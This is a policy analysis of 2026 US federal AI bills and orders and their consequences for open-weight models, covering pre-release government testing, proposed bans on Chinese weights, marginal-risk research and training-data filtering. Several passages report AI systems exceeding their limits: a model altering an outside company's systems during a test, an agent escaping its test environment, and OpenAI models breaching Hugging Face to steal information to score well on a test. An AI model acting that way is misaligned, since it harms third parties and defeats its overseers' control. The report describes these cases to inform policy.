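On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order sets no threshold for computation, cost or revenue, so even a small nonprofit's model could qualify if it were good enough at hacking.

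The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in training is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

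The order does not mention open weights or exclude developers who plan to publish them. The 30 days would be no harder for these developers than for a closed company, since their weights are still secret before release. A project that posts snapshots of its model during training, however, could not show the model to the government before everyone else. Volunteers would also struggle to prepare for tests they cannot run themselves. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that developers may learn little about how the government evaluated their model and may have limited means of contesting a designation.

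One section of the order should reassure open projects because it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models, and posting weights is almost certainly a form of publishing. But this limit applies only to that section. The government could still use other powers, such as export controls, and the order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

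The review soon looked less than voluntary. In an announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was starting its GPT-5.6 models with a limited preview for a few trusted partners. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this bad news, because OpenAI had planned to give everyone access that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch". The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, so officials were influencing the timing of a model's release before it was due.

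In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the review programme "voluntary in name only", since a company that refuses may face export controls or some other intervention. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also reports that the review "apparently excludes" open-weight models, though officials have disclosed too little for outsiders to confirm this. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association.

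The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, version 1.2, and he sees no reason why that should spare the newer model the same scrutiny. The tests in the order measure what a model can do, and removing its refusals does not make it worse at hacking. The usual objection to testing open models, that anyone can strip out their safeguards after release, is a reason not to rely on the safeguards but does not make these tests less useful.

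More recently, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It is also unclear whether publishers of weights have to comply.

### From audits to a power to block

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a milder proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would give permanent legal status to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and have outside auditors check developers' safety practices. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

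This draft would have exempted small nonprofits because it covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas California and New York impose some duties on anyone who trains a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state rules on developing frontier models, including conditions on their release, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could displace the existing state frontier laws. A research institute with $20 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would then probably have had no federal or state frontier duties during those three years.

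The definition of catastrophic risk was a bigger concern for larger publishers of weights. The state laws count only deaths or damage from a single incident, and the Great American AI Act dropped that condition. Suppose 30 criminals use copies of one published model in separate attacks, each causing $40 million of damage. Each attack is far below the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, but together they cause $1.2 billion of damage. A company that runs its own model might notice the pattern after a few attacks and close the accounts, which a publisher of weights cannot do.

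On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan, with four cosponsors, turned the part of the draft on frontier models into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as California does, and has government-licensed private "independent verification organisations" audit them. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by regulation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), which mentions no power to lower them. The power to raise them partly meets a request Mozilla and EleutherAI made of California in 2024, that regulators be able to relax the criteria as models proved safe.

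The bill's incident-reporting rules are stricter than those in the state laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July text, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident, including unauthorised access to a model's weights, require no harm. As under the state laws, a developer whose licence restricts users could have more to report than one with an open licence, but under the bill a download that the licence forbids might count even if it caused no harm.

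Another bill from the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act, revived an idea that California had abandoned. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, and would require the companies to build the technical means to do so. As with SB 1047's first shutdown clause, the effect on open-weight models depends on whether the duty covers copies that other people run.

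By autumn, lawmakers were proposing to let the government stop AI releases. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating one such bill, which would also impose a duty of care on developers. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 and draft text on December 2. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

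| Proposal | Who would test models | Who could stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (September) | Still in dispute | The federal government, though the company could go to court | Overridden |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December) | Government evaluators working inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Stay in force |
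| MONITOR Act (December) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, which must approve a model before its release | Stay in force |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the proposals. Under it, models would have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test them even before a company used them internally. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues describe only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

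All four proposals target the most advanced models. According to Stan, Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models, and all three keep their best models closed. Whether open developers would have to submit a model depends on how the final text defines "most advanced". If it means a fixed level of capability, open models would reach that level within months, based on the lag Mozilla measured. If it means more capable than competing models, open models that trail the leaders would stay outside the law however dangerous they became.

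### How approval would affect an open release

The way approval works has some consequences for open weights, which Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover. Suppose reviewers clear a model, and a month after its release someone discovers that it can help design a dangerous virus. A company that runs the model itself can block such requests the same day, so people had that help for one month. If the weights are public, people will have it until better models make this one irrelevant, perhaps three years later. Assuming misuse is equally likely in every month, the expected harm from the reviewers' mistake is 36 times as great for the open model.

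A regulator who understands that the risks of an open release last longer will demand more evidence before approving one, or will reject more of them. Open-source advocates can fairly reply that the benefits last longer too. A hospital that downloaded a good model will still have it in three years, even if the developer has gone bankrupt. But an official who approves a model that later helps to kill people will have to answer for it, while few people will complain about useful software they never received. An approval system therefore tends to err against open releases unless the law requires reviewers to weigh what the public would lose.

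A blocked release also harms some developers more than others. OpenAI could show GPT-5.6 to selected partners while it waited for the government, and a company in that position may be able to charge for the preview. A nonprofit with no service of its own can offer only the weights, so it gets no benefit from the model until it can publish them.

Open developers can stage part of a release. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed starting with a monitored API and moving towards full publication only as the evidence supports it, according to the marketing blog SmarterX. In the example above, a few months of monitored access might have revealed the virus problem while the developer could still withhold the weights. This stage costs money for servers and for staff to monitor use, so it suits a company better than a small institute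 like EleutherAI, unless a public computing cluster or a friendly cloud provider hosts the model.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a similar approach as a general rule. It says developers should open a model "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated", and not because of ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Proving that a model is safe after every possible modification may be impossible, as the California Assembly committee suspected in 2024. A workable rule would have to specify how much testing is enough.

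Reviewers would also need to decide which version of a model to test. For an open release, as under SB 1047, that would have to include a copy without its safeguards. Deciding which derivatives need approval would be harder. The derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone would overwhelm any agency if each needed approval, but exempting all derivatives would let a company take a harmless approved model, retrain it heavily and publish the result without review. The July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves the definition of a "substantial" modification to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to write the rule and would have to consult the public. That consultation could matter more than the bill itself to communities that fine-tune other people's models.

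The SAFE AI Act envisages government evaluators working inside a company, which would suit an open project poorly if its contributors work from home in a dozen countries. Slater complains that safety proposals too often assume a single company is in control. The same assumption affects the bill's liability rules. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and it is unclear how that would work when someone else is running a modified copy.

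The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also calls for "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". An order issued before publication would work as well on an open model as on a closed one. An order issued afterwards could reach the developer's download page, American hosting sites and businesses that obey the law, but not private copies. Most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months, so a developer who expected reviewers to object to a model would have a reason to publish it before then, and no later rule could undo that release.

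The Open Source Initiative, Mozilla, EleutherAI, the Linux Foundation, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future have no known response to the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act or the revised FRONTIER Act. They may well have views they have not yet published, since two of the three texts were only days old in early December. Beyer said that the sponsors were still seeking expert comments before finishing the SAFE AI Act. The nonprofits would have a strong interest in commenting, because their earlier statements don't settle whether they would accept government testing that ends in approval or refusal.

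### The plan to restrict Chinese weights

In July 2026 the administration was weighing trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order aimed at open models, especially those from Chinese labs, according to the Open Source Initiative, which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report about American AI executives alarmed by Chinese models. MacCarthy writes that officials presented the measures as retaliation for distillation, alleging that Chinese labs had trained their models on the output of closed American ones.

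A block-list normally stops Americans from doing business with a named company. That works badly for open weights, because someone who downloads a free model may have no dealings with its developer. To keep the model out, the government would have to forbid people to use it or sites to host it. It would also have to decide how to treat other models derived from it. For example, a hospital in Ohio might run a medical model that a university in Texas made by fine-tuning Qwen. Most of that model's weights would come from China, but the university and the hospital would both be American.

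The plan prompted a large campaign against restrictions, and by mid-August MacCarthy was calling the campaign successful. Chinese open models stayed on the American market without review. No ban is known to have followed, but in August the Open Source Initiative's director, O'Brien (2026), was still warning members in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* that Washington was considering block-lists and executive orders.

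### The Open Source Initiative's case

The Open Source Initiative responded in the week of the newspaper report with an essay, *Openness Made All of This Possible*. It accepted that a "more mindful approach" to developing and releasing AI is sensible given what models can now do, but objected to shutting Americans out of models that the rest of the world would keep using. "Restrictions do not make those models disappear," it wrote, and predicted that American researchers would lose sight of them.

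The essay begins by pointing out that researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind modern AI, for anyone to use, and that closed labs still train their models with open-source software. The initiative cites estimates that companies would have to spend about 3.5 times as much as they do now, or nearly $9 trillion, to rebuild what open-source software gives them. This is a good argument for looking after open-source software, but it has little bearing on Chinese weights, because a ban on Qwen would not stop anyone from using Linux or PyTorch.

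Its argument about startups is more relevant. A company that runs an open model keeps its data on its own machines, can stay with a version it has tested, and can use the model without an internet connection. Without open models, many startups would have to buy access from a few closed providers, and the initiative says some of these providers were lobbying for the restrictions. These advantages come from having the weights and do not depend on the training code or data, which most of these models are released without. The initiative was therefore defending many models that do not meet its own definition of open-source AI.

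The initiative had made related points to the White House before. In comments on the national AI research strategy, it warned that confining AI development to proprietary systems would disadvantage smaller competitors and researchers while international rivals gained ground. In its response to the administration's AI Action Plan, it took a bolder position than many of its allies did in July, citing research that, by its account, found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones.

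The initiative proposes labelling and evaluating open models instead of a ban. It points to the Vision on AI Openness, a G7 paper it helped write, which gives governments common terms for degrees of openness. It also wants funding for evaluation research, open datasets and maintainers of shared software. Evaluation would help a hospital choose between models, but the essay doesn't explain what should happen if an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous.

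### The letter of July 24

The campaign's main document was an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia organised it, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed within days, after their absence drew news coverage. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign but said it opposed a ban.

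More than 250 organisations signed, most of them companies that sell products. The exceptions most relevant to this report are the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and EleutherAI. The Open Source Initiative is not on the list of signatories, although it argued for much the same policy. Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future are not on it either, and they have no known position on the proposed restrictions.

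The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights once they are released, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The Linux Foundation restated these risks three days later but mentioned only the difficulty of tracing. The signatories were more candid, because regulators' biggest worry about an open release is that it cannot be undone.

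They respond to these risks by arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. These are good reasons not to prohibit open weights in general, but weaker reasons to publish any particular model. A hospital's security team can use an open model to find and fix holes in its software, but nobody can protect people against a new virus in the same way, so equal access helps defenders much less against biological threats.

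The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They differ most on this point from *Beyond the Binary*, which asks for evidence of safety before release. Waiting for a demonstrated harm is reasonable when regulators can act on what they learn, but once a model's weights are published, they can apply the lesson only to the next model. That may be acceptable if the harm is a few thousand fraudulent emails, but it is a poor rule for a pandemic, and the letter does not distinguish between the two cases.

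Proposed restrictions on Chinese models prompted the letter, but it never mentions China. It asks policymakers in general terms to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give startups and researchers more access to computing, and pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools. It takes no position on government testing before release. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" by also winning them an exemption from review, which the letter does not request.

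### Distillation

In the letter's last request, the signatories warn policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. They call distillation a widely used technique for improving and evaluating models. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with them.

They do not say where the line is between legitimate and illegitimate distillation. A university that trains a small model on the answers of a larger open one, with permission, is clearly acting legitimately, while a lab that opens thousands of accounts under false names to copy a closed model is not. Many community projects fall in between because they use text that closed models generated and somebody else posted online. Their developers may not know which model wrote it, or whether the company's terms allowed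 anyone to train on it. A broad ban would threaten these projects much more than a large lab, which can check its sources or pay for a licence. The Linux Foundation, one of the nonprofits, repeated the warning about distillation in its own statement.

A bill introduced the day before the letter shows what a targeted measure might look like. Sponsored by Schiff, the Republican Senator Jim Banks and one House member from each party, it would let AI companies share information about distillation attacks from foreign adversaries (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). If a group of suspicious accounts moved from one provider to another, the companies could warn each other without breaking competition rules. The bill would target the copying itself without restricting people who download the finished model.

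### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Linux Foundation followed its signature by announcing on July 27 that it was a founding partner of the Open Secure AI Alliance, with Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and 32 others, nearly all of them companies. The alliance plans to develop open tools for finding and fixing weaknesses in AI software. Nvidia contributed NOOA, a framework that makes it easier to test and trace what an AI agent does.

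NOOA works on the "harness", the software that gives a model information about its surroundings and lets it take actions such as running a program. The Linux Foundation argues that safety debates focus too much on the model, because the harness largely determines how an agent behaves in practice. It reports that several smaller models in a well-designed harness have often outperformed a larger frontier model. If so, a review that tests only the weights may underestimate what people can do with them, which is a problem for both the federal bills and open developers.

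A better harness helps a business keep its agent within set limits, but it doesn't stop a criminal from running the same weights in a different harness. The alliance therefore addresses accidents and software flaws more than deliberate misuse, while the bills focus at least as much on misuse.

The foundation told policymakers that the important distinction is between "transparent and secure" and "opaque and unexamined" AI, whatever its licence. It added that openness alone does not guarantee trust, and that AI still needs rigorous testing, strong safeguards and human oversight. A supporter of the SAFE AI Act could agree with all of this. If applied, the standard would count against an open-weight model whose developer keeps its training data and test results secret, and would support independent testing before release. The foundation has not said whether the testing should be compulsory.

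### Would the models disappear?

MacCarthy gives the fullest answer to the claim that restrictions cannot work. He would ban only models that have failed a safety assessment. As an example of the danger, he cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. This shows that the model no longer refuses, though the answer isn't necessarily a usable recipe.

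MacCarthy argues that people would have to download an outlawed model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He says a ban would push the model onto the dark web, where ordinary companies and users don't go. He compares the objection that only bad actors would keep their copies to the slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns", which has not stopped many countries from banning guns.

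He is right about businesses. If the government outlawed a model, American companies would drop it within days because their lawyers and insurers would insist. Far fewer copies would be running, so there would be fewer accidents, and a restriction could work well against dangers that come from ordinary use. One such danger is an agent breaking out of its test environment, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did, according to researchers MacCarthy cites.

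The case for a ban is much weaker against a determined attacker. Weights are files, and people can share them through foreign websites, file-sharing networks or a hard drive in the post. They are more like pirated films than guns, because a gun can be in only one place at a time. Most people pay for films, but anyone determined to get a free copy can find one. A ban also would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

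The largest models are harder to run than to obtain. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. To run it, an attacker would need at least 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or seven if the weights were compressed to half a byte each. Few criminals own such equipment. Most would have to rent it, and a rule for American cloud companies could hinder them. But they could still rent abroad, and providers don't normally inspect what their customers run. A model with 12 billion parameters, the size of EleutherAI's largest Pythia, needs only 12 gigabytes and can run on a good gaming computer, where a cloud rule wouldn't apply.

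The Open Source Initiative is right that restrictions would not make the models disappear, but they could make the models rare in American business. The benefit of that depends on the danger in question. The initiative's other claim, that a ban would stop American researchers from studying the models, applies only to a ban with no exceptions. Congress could let universities, security firms and government evaluators keep studying a model while barring it from commercial products. Even then, defenders who need a model at short notice, as Hugging Face did in July, might not be approved users.

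MacCarthy thinks the real difficulty is developers and computers outside US jurisdiction, and he proposes that the United States cooperate with China on a few narrow risks. He argues that the United States would have more leverage if every model had to pass an American safety review before entering the US market. That may work on a Chinese company that sells subscriptions to Americans, but a lab that gives its weights away earns nothing from American downloads, so it has less to lose if it is kept out of the US market.

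### More American open models

In September the Open Source Initiative backed a different response to the popularity of Chinese weights. As policy lead of the Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and nonprofits led by Carnegie Mellon University, it helped to write a statement calling for the United States to develop more open models of its own. The statement also calls for investment and for "a strategic approach that moves beyond the status quo", with new partners from industry, academia and government. In the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), Katie Steen-James says that open models promote competition through local control and lower costs.

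A supply of good American models would make businesses less dependent on Chinese ones without a ban, and would give Americans more influence over how developers tested their models. But the Chinese weights would still be available, and publishing a dangerous model would be just as risky if its developer were American. The plan would also conflict with the bills before Congress. An American university that trained an open frontier model might need the government's approval to publish it, while a lab in Hangzhou could post a similar model without that approval. Unless hosting sites also had to refuse models that had not passed a review, the new rules would restrict the releases that the forum wants to encourage but not the Chinese ones.

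## The safety evidence behind the positions

Much of what open-source organisations tell lawmakers depends on the testable claims that open weights add little to existing dangers, that closed models are not clearly safer, and that defenders need open models too. The best-known studies date from 2024, when open models were far weaker than they are now, and some of the findings no longer hold.

### Measuring marginal risk

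*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds to what people could already do. The method covers one kind of misuse at a time. For example, a model that explains how a disease spreads adds no danger if any textbook explains it equally well. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities. Others came from EleutherAI, the Open Source Initiative, Hugging Face, GitHub, Mozilla.ai and Meta, which all had a stake in the findings.

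The authors applied the method to attackers who use AI to search software for flaws.

| Step | Question | Answer in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers would look for flaws they can exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Already serious: an attacker needs only one flaw, and free search tools have existed for years |
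| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders who run the same tools first |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | The authors knew of no attacker who had used one successfully for this |
| 5. Ease of defence | Could society cope with the added risk? | Probably: the same models help defenders, who have better access to their own systems |
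| 6. Assumptions | What could make the answer wrong? | Defenders might lose their lead in tools or fail to invest, or better models might favour attackers |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they found a considerable one for fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open models let people without any skill make them of anyone they chose on a laptop or phone, and victims had already suffered.

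An open model's marginal risk also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that, of 100 criminals attempting a fraud, two would succeed with the internet alone, three with a closed model that blocks some of their requests, and five with an open model. The open model's marginal risk is three additional frauds compared with the internet alone, but two compared with the closed model.

For software flaws, the answer to the fourth step has become much less reassuring since 2024, although the new evidence comes from researchers rather than criminal attacks. In October 2026, a report listed on *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks such releases, found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users,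 so anyone could see what was wrong with the version people were still running.

A closed model might do the same, and its provider would struggle to prevent it. As Kapoor and colleagues noted, looking for flaws is not necessarily misuse, so a provider has to tell security staff and criminals apart. The more promising remedy is in the fifth step, where Firefox's developers could deliver fixes faster or publish them later.

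The authors acknowledged that their method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, or count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. It also cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. They considered only deliberate misuse, not scenarios in which AI systems escape human control.

### What NTIA concluded in 2024

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried it out and received 332 comments.

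EleutherAI told the NTIA that restrictions would be costly and bring comparatively little benefit, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. It argued that people who use an open model can study how it behaves and inspect its training data for signs that the model is unsafe for their purpose. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, drafted a joint letter, which the Open Source Initiative signed. GitHub asked the NTIA to weigh empirical evidence of harm against the benefits of open weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (MIRI, 2024) wrote mainly about a different danger, that people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

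NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) assessed open models by their marginal risk, an approach that commenters generally supported. It compared them with closed models and other technologies, such as search engines. For decisions about restricting a future model, it added a comparison with open models already released, since nobody can withdraw those.

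That last comparison makes sense for a single decision but can mislead over time. If each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, no single release looks important, but together they raise it by ten points. NTIA saw part of this problem when it warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another one.

NTIA found, on the evidence then available, that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It also noted that making such a weapon takes materials, equipment and expertise as well as information. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, and thought that in the near term open models might help attackers most with deceptive messages.

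NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled out future ones. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks grew large enough. It included a sample grid of how officials might decide. In one case, a model could help someone make a weapon only if that person had a specialised doctorate and bought from heavily regulated suppliers, and the government would do nothing. If a specialised master's degree were enough and the suppliers faced no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials.

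NTIA's advice was more demanding of open developers than "monitor, don't restrict" suggests. NTIA wanted the government to decide which models should undergo testing before their developers published the weights. It also warned that proof of a danger might arrive only after a dangerous model was public, and admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks. The federal review that began in 2026 apparently leaves out open-weight models, so the government has done less on testing than NTIA recommended.

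In July 2024, NTIA called loss of human control speculative and declined to discuss it in depth, because AI agents could not yet carry out complex tasks on their own. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, so MIRI's concern now deserves more attention than NTIA gave it.

### The "no evidence" statement

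In July 2026 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) wrote that research it had cited to the White House "found no evidence" that publishing a model's weights makes misuse more likely. The statement goes back to a March 2025 letter, published in *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* (2025). In it, the OSI wrote that researchers "have not found evidence" that models with open weights are more vulnerable to cybersecurity threats or misuse than "closed software". That sentence ends a paragraph about the security of open-source code, and the letter names no study.

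The 2026 wording is stronger because it suggests that someone looked for a difference and found none. Neither of the two major 2024 reviews supports that. Kapoor and colleagues, who included the initiative's Stefano Maffulli, judged the research too thin to settle the question for most kinds of misuse, but found that open models add considerable risk for fake sexual images. NTIA found that users can remove safeguards more easily from open models than from closed ones. The claim was therefore too broad even in 2025.

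Newer tests also count against open-weight release. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it. This partly reflects its developer's choices, since a closed model could be equally compliant, but only the closed model's provider could later add refusals for every user.

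According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the International AI Safety Report, a UK-led assessment, warned that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments.

It is much harder to establish whether people misuse open models more often. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted groups linked to foreign governments that were using ChatGPT for cyber operations. NTIA observed that such groups evidently use closed models even when open ones are available. But OpenAI could find these users because their requests passed through its servers. If they had run an open model on their own machines, its publisher would not have seen their requests, so a low number of known cases could reflect either little misuse or poor detection.

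### How far behind open models are

NTIA wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", its name for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Several groups now publish estimates of this gap. A simple way to calculate it is to find the first closed model to reach the open model's score, then count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index of capability. On this index, the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured hacking skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro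 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The most capable models in AISI's tests have always been closed.

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Length of task that models can complete, September 2026 | 4.4 |

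The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. Open models may do better on public tests partly because their training data included similar questions. All these figures leave out unreleased models. OpenAI and its rivals have stronger models in testing, so open models are further behind the labs' best models than behind their released ones.

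### Why a few months matter

Suppose that in January a closed model becomes the first that can find serious flaws in hospital software, and its developer gives only security teams access to that ability. If open models are six months behind, hospitals have until about July to fix the flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. Going by the middle of each range, defenders have lost about two and a half months. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

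Opponents of restrictions see the same short gap as evidence that limiting access achieves little. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open models had overtaken the debate about limiting access to closed models' hacking abilities. He was responding to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that organisations must prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Calling the debate moot goes too far, because a security team can fix many flaws in six months. But a delay helps only organisations that use it, and some hospitals take longer than six months to update their equipment.

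The gap between open and closed models also affects marginal risk. When an open model catches up with a closed one, honest customers gain privacy and lower costs, but they could already buy much the same ability. The people who gain a new ability are those the closed provider would have refused or banned. They include criminals, but also legitimate security researchers whose requests set off a filter.

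Open and closed models both develop faster than legislation. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If open models stay six months behind closed ones, they will by then have matched closed models released a year after the act became law.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned from its main training data, so what it learned there stays in the weights when someone removes the refusals. Customers can sometimes remove refusals from closed models too, but NTIA noted that a provider can screen what customers send to the model and add safety examples to the customers' training data. Neither measure works reliably on published weights.

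Researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere tested a different approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They kept dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can recover what a model never learned just by removing its refusals. They used a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text about such threats.

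The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on 300 million tokens of text. That is about 1,500 times as much text as a California Assembly committee thought could start to change an ordinary model's behaviour. Safeguards added after training had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering is therefore one of the few safeguards that an open developer can expect to keep working after release.

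Filtering dangerous information out of training data has serious limits. The filtered models could still use such information when someone supplied it in the request or through a search tool, so the researchers recommended filtering as one of several layers of protection. They also measured knowledge related to biological threats, not whether anyone could make a weapon, and their models were tiny by frontier standards. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data.

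Filtering training data is probably less suitable as a safeguard against cyberattacks. A developer can remove specialised texts on dangerous viruses and keep most of biology, but the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing it. The filter might also remove some material that vaccine researchers would find useful. A community project that builds on someone else's weights cannot use the method, because filtering has to happen before training.

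If one nonprofit filters its training data while a more capable unfiltered model is free to download, attackers can use that model instead, so the filtering protects hardly anyone. Filtering would do much more good if all the leading publishers of model weights adopted it, including the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models. Even then, better safeguards in future models would do nothing about those already released, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out about image generators.

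### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 bears on the claim that closed models are safer. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public, and it did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

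Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models involved in the breach included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. The models were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

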